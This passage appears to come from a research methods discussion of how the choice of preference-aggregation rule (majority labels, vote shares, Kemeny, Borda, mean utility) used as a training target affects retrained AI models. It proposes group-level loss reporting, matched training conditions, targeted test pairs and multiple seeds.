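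The researchers should also report losses by group. On the range-normalized scale, Group 1 loses nothing under A, while every other persona loses 1, the full distance from its best outcome to its worst. Under B, each persona in Groups 1 and 2 loses 0.5 and Group 3 loses nothing. The means of 0.52 and 0.575 show little of this difference.

Training on each target needs to use the same starting model, questions and number of steps. The labels should also be equally confident. Otherwise, a model trained on hard majority labels might differ from one trained on vote shares because its labels are more certain, even if both targets rank the outcomes in the same order. Dickerson and colleagues improved four models' predictions of people's kidney decisions with 3,960 training examples, so the retraining need not take much data.

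An overall accuracy score could easily hide the effect of the choice of rule. The retrained model in the citizen-assembly experiment disagreed with the panel's majority on 9.4% of test questions, while the kidney rankings differed on at most 7.1% of pairs. The researchers should therefore test the models on new pairs that the targets rank in opposite orders. If two targets reversed 4% of the 1,225 pairs, only 49 pairs would qualify, so the list of outcomes should include many that divide the panel.

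Researchers would also need to train several models on the same target, with different random seeds and newly drawn panels. The choice of rule matters in practice only if models trained on different targets differ more than models trained on the same target do. They could then use open-ended questions and tasks to test whether the difference extends beyond the questionnaire.

Some of this work needs no new training or personas. Chooi and colleagues already have complete rankings from 100 personas of 100 statements on each of six topics, which are enough to compare Kemeny's rule with Borda scores. Aouad and colleagues have a separately fitted utility for each of 200 personas, so they could add mean utility to the comparison.
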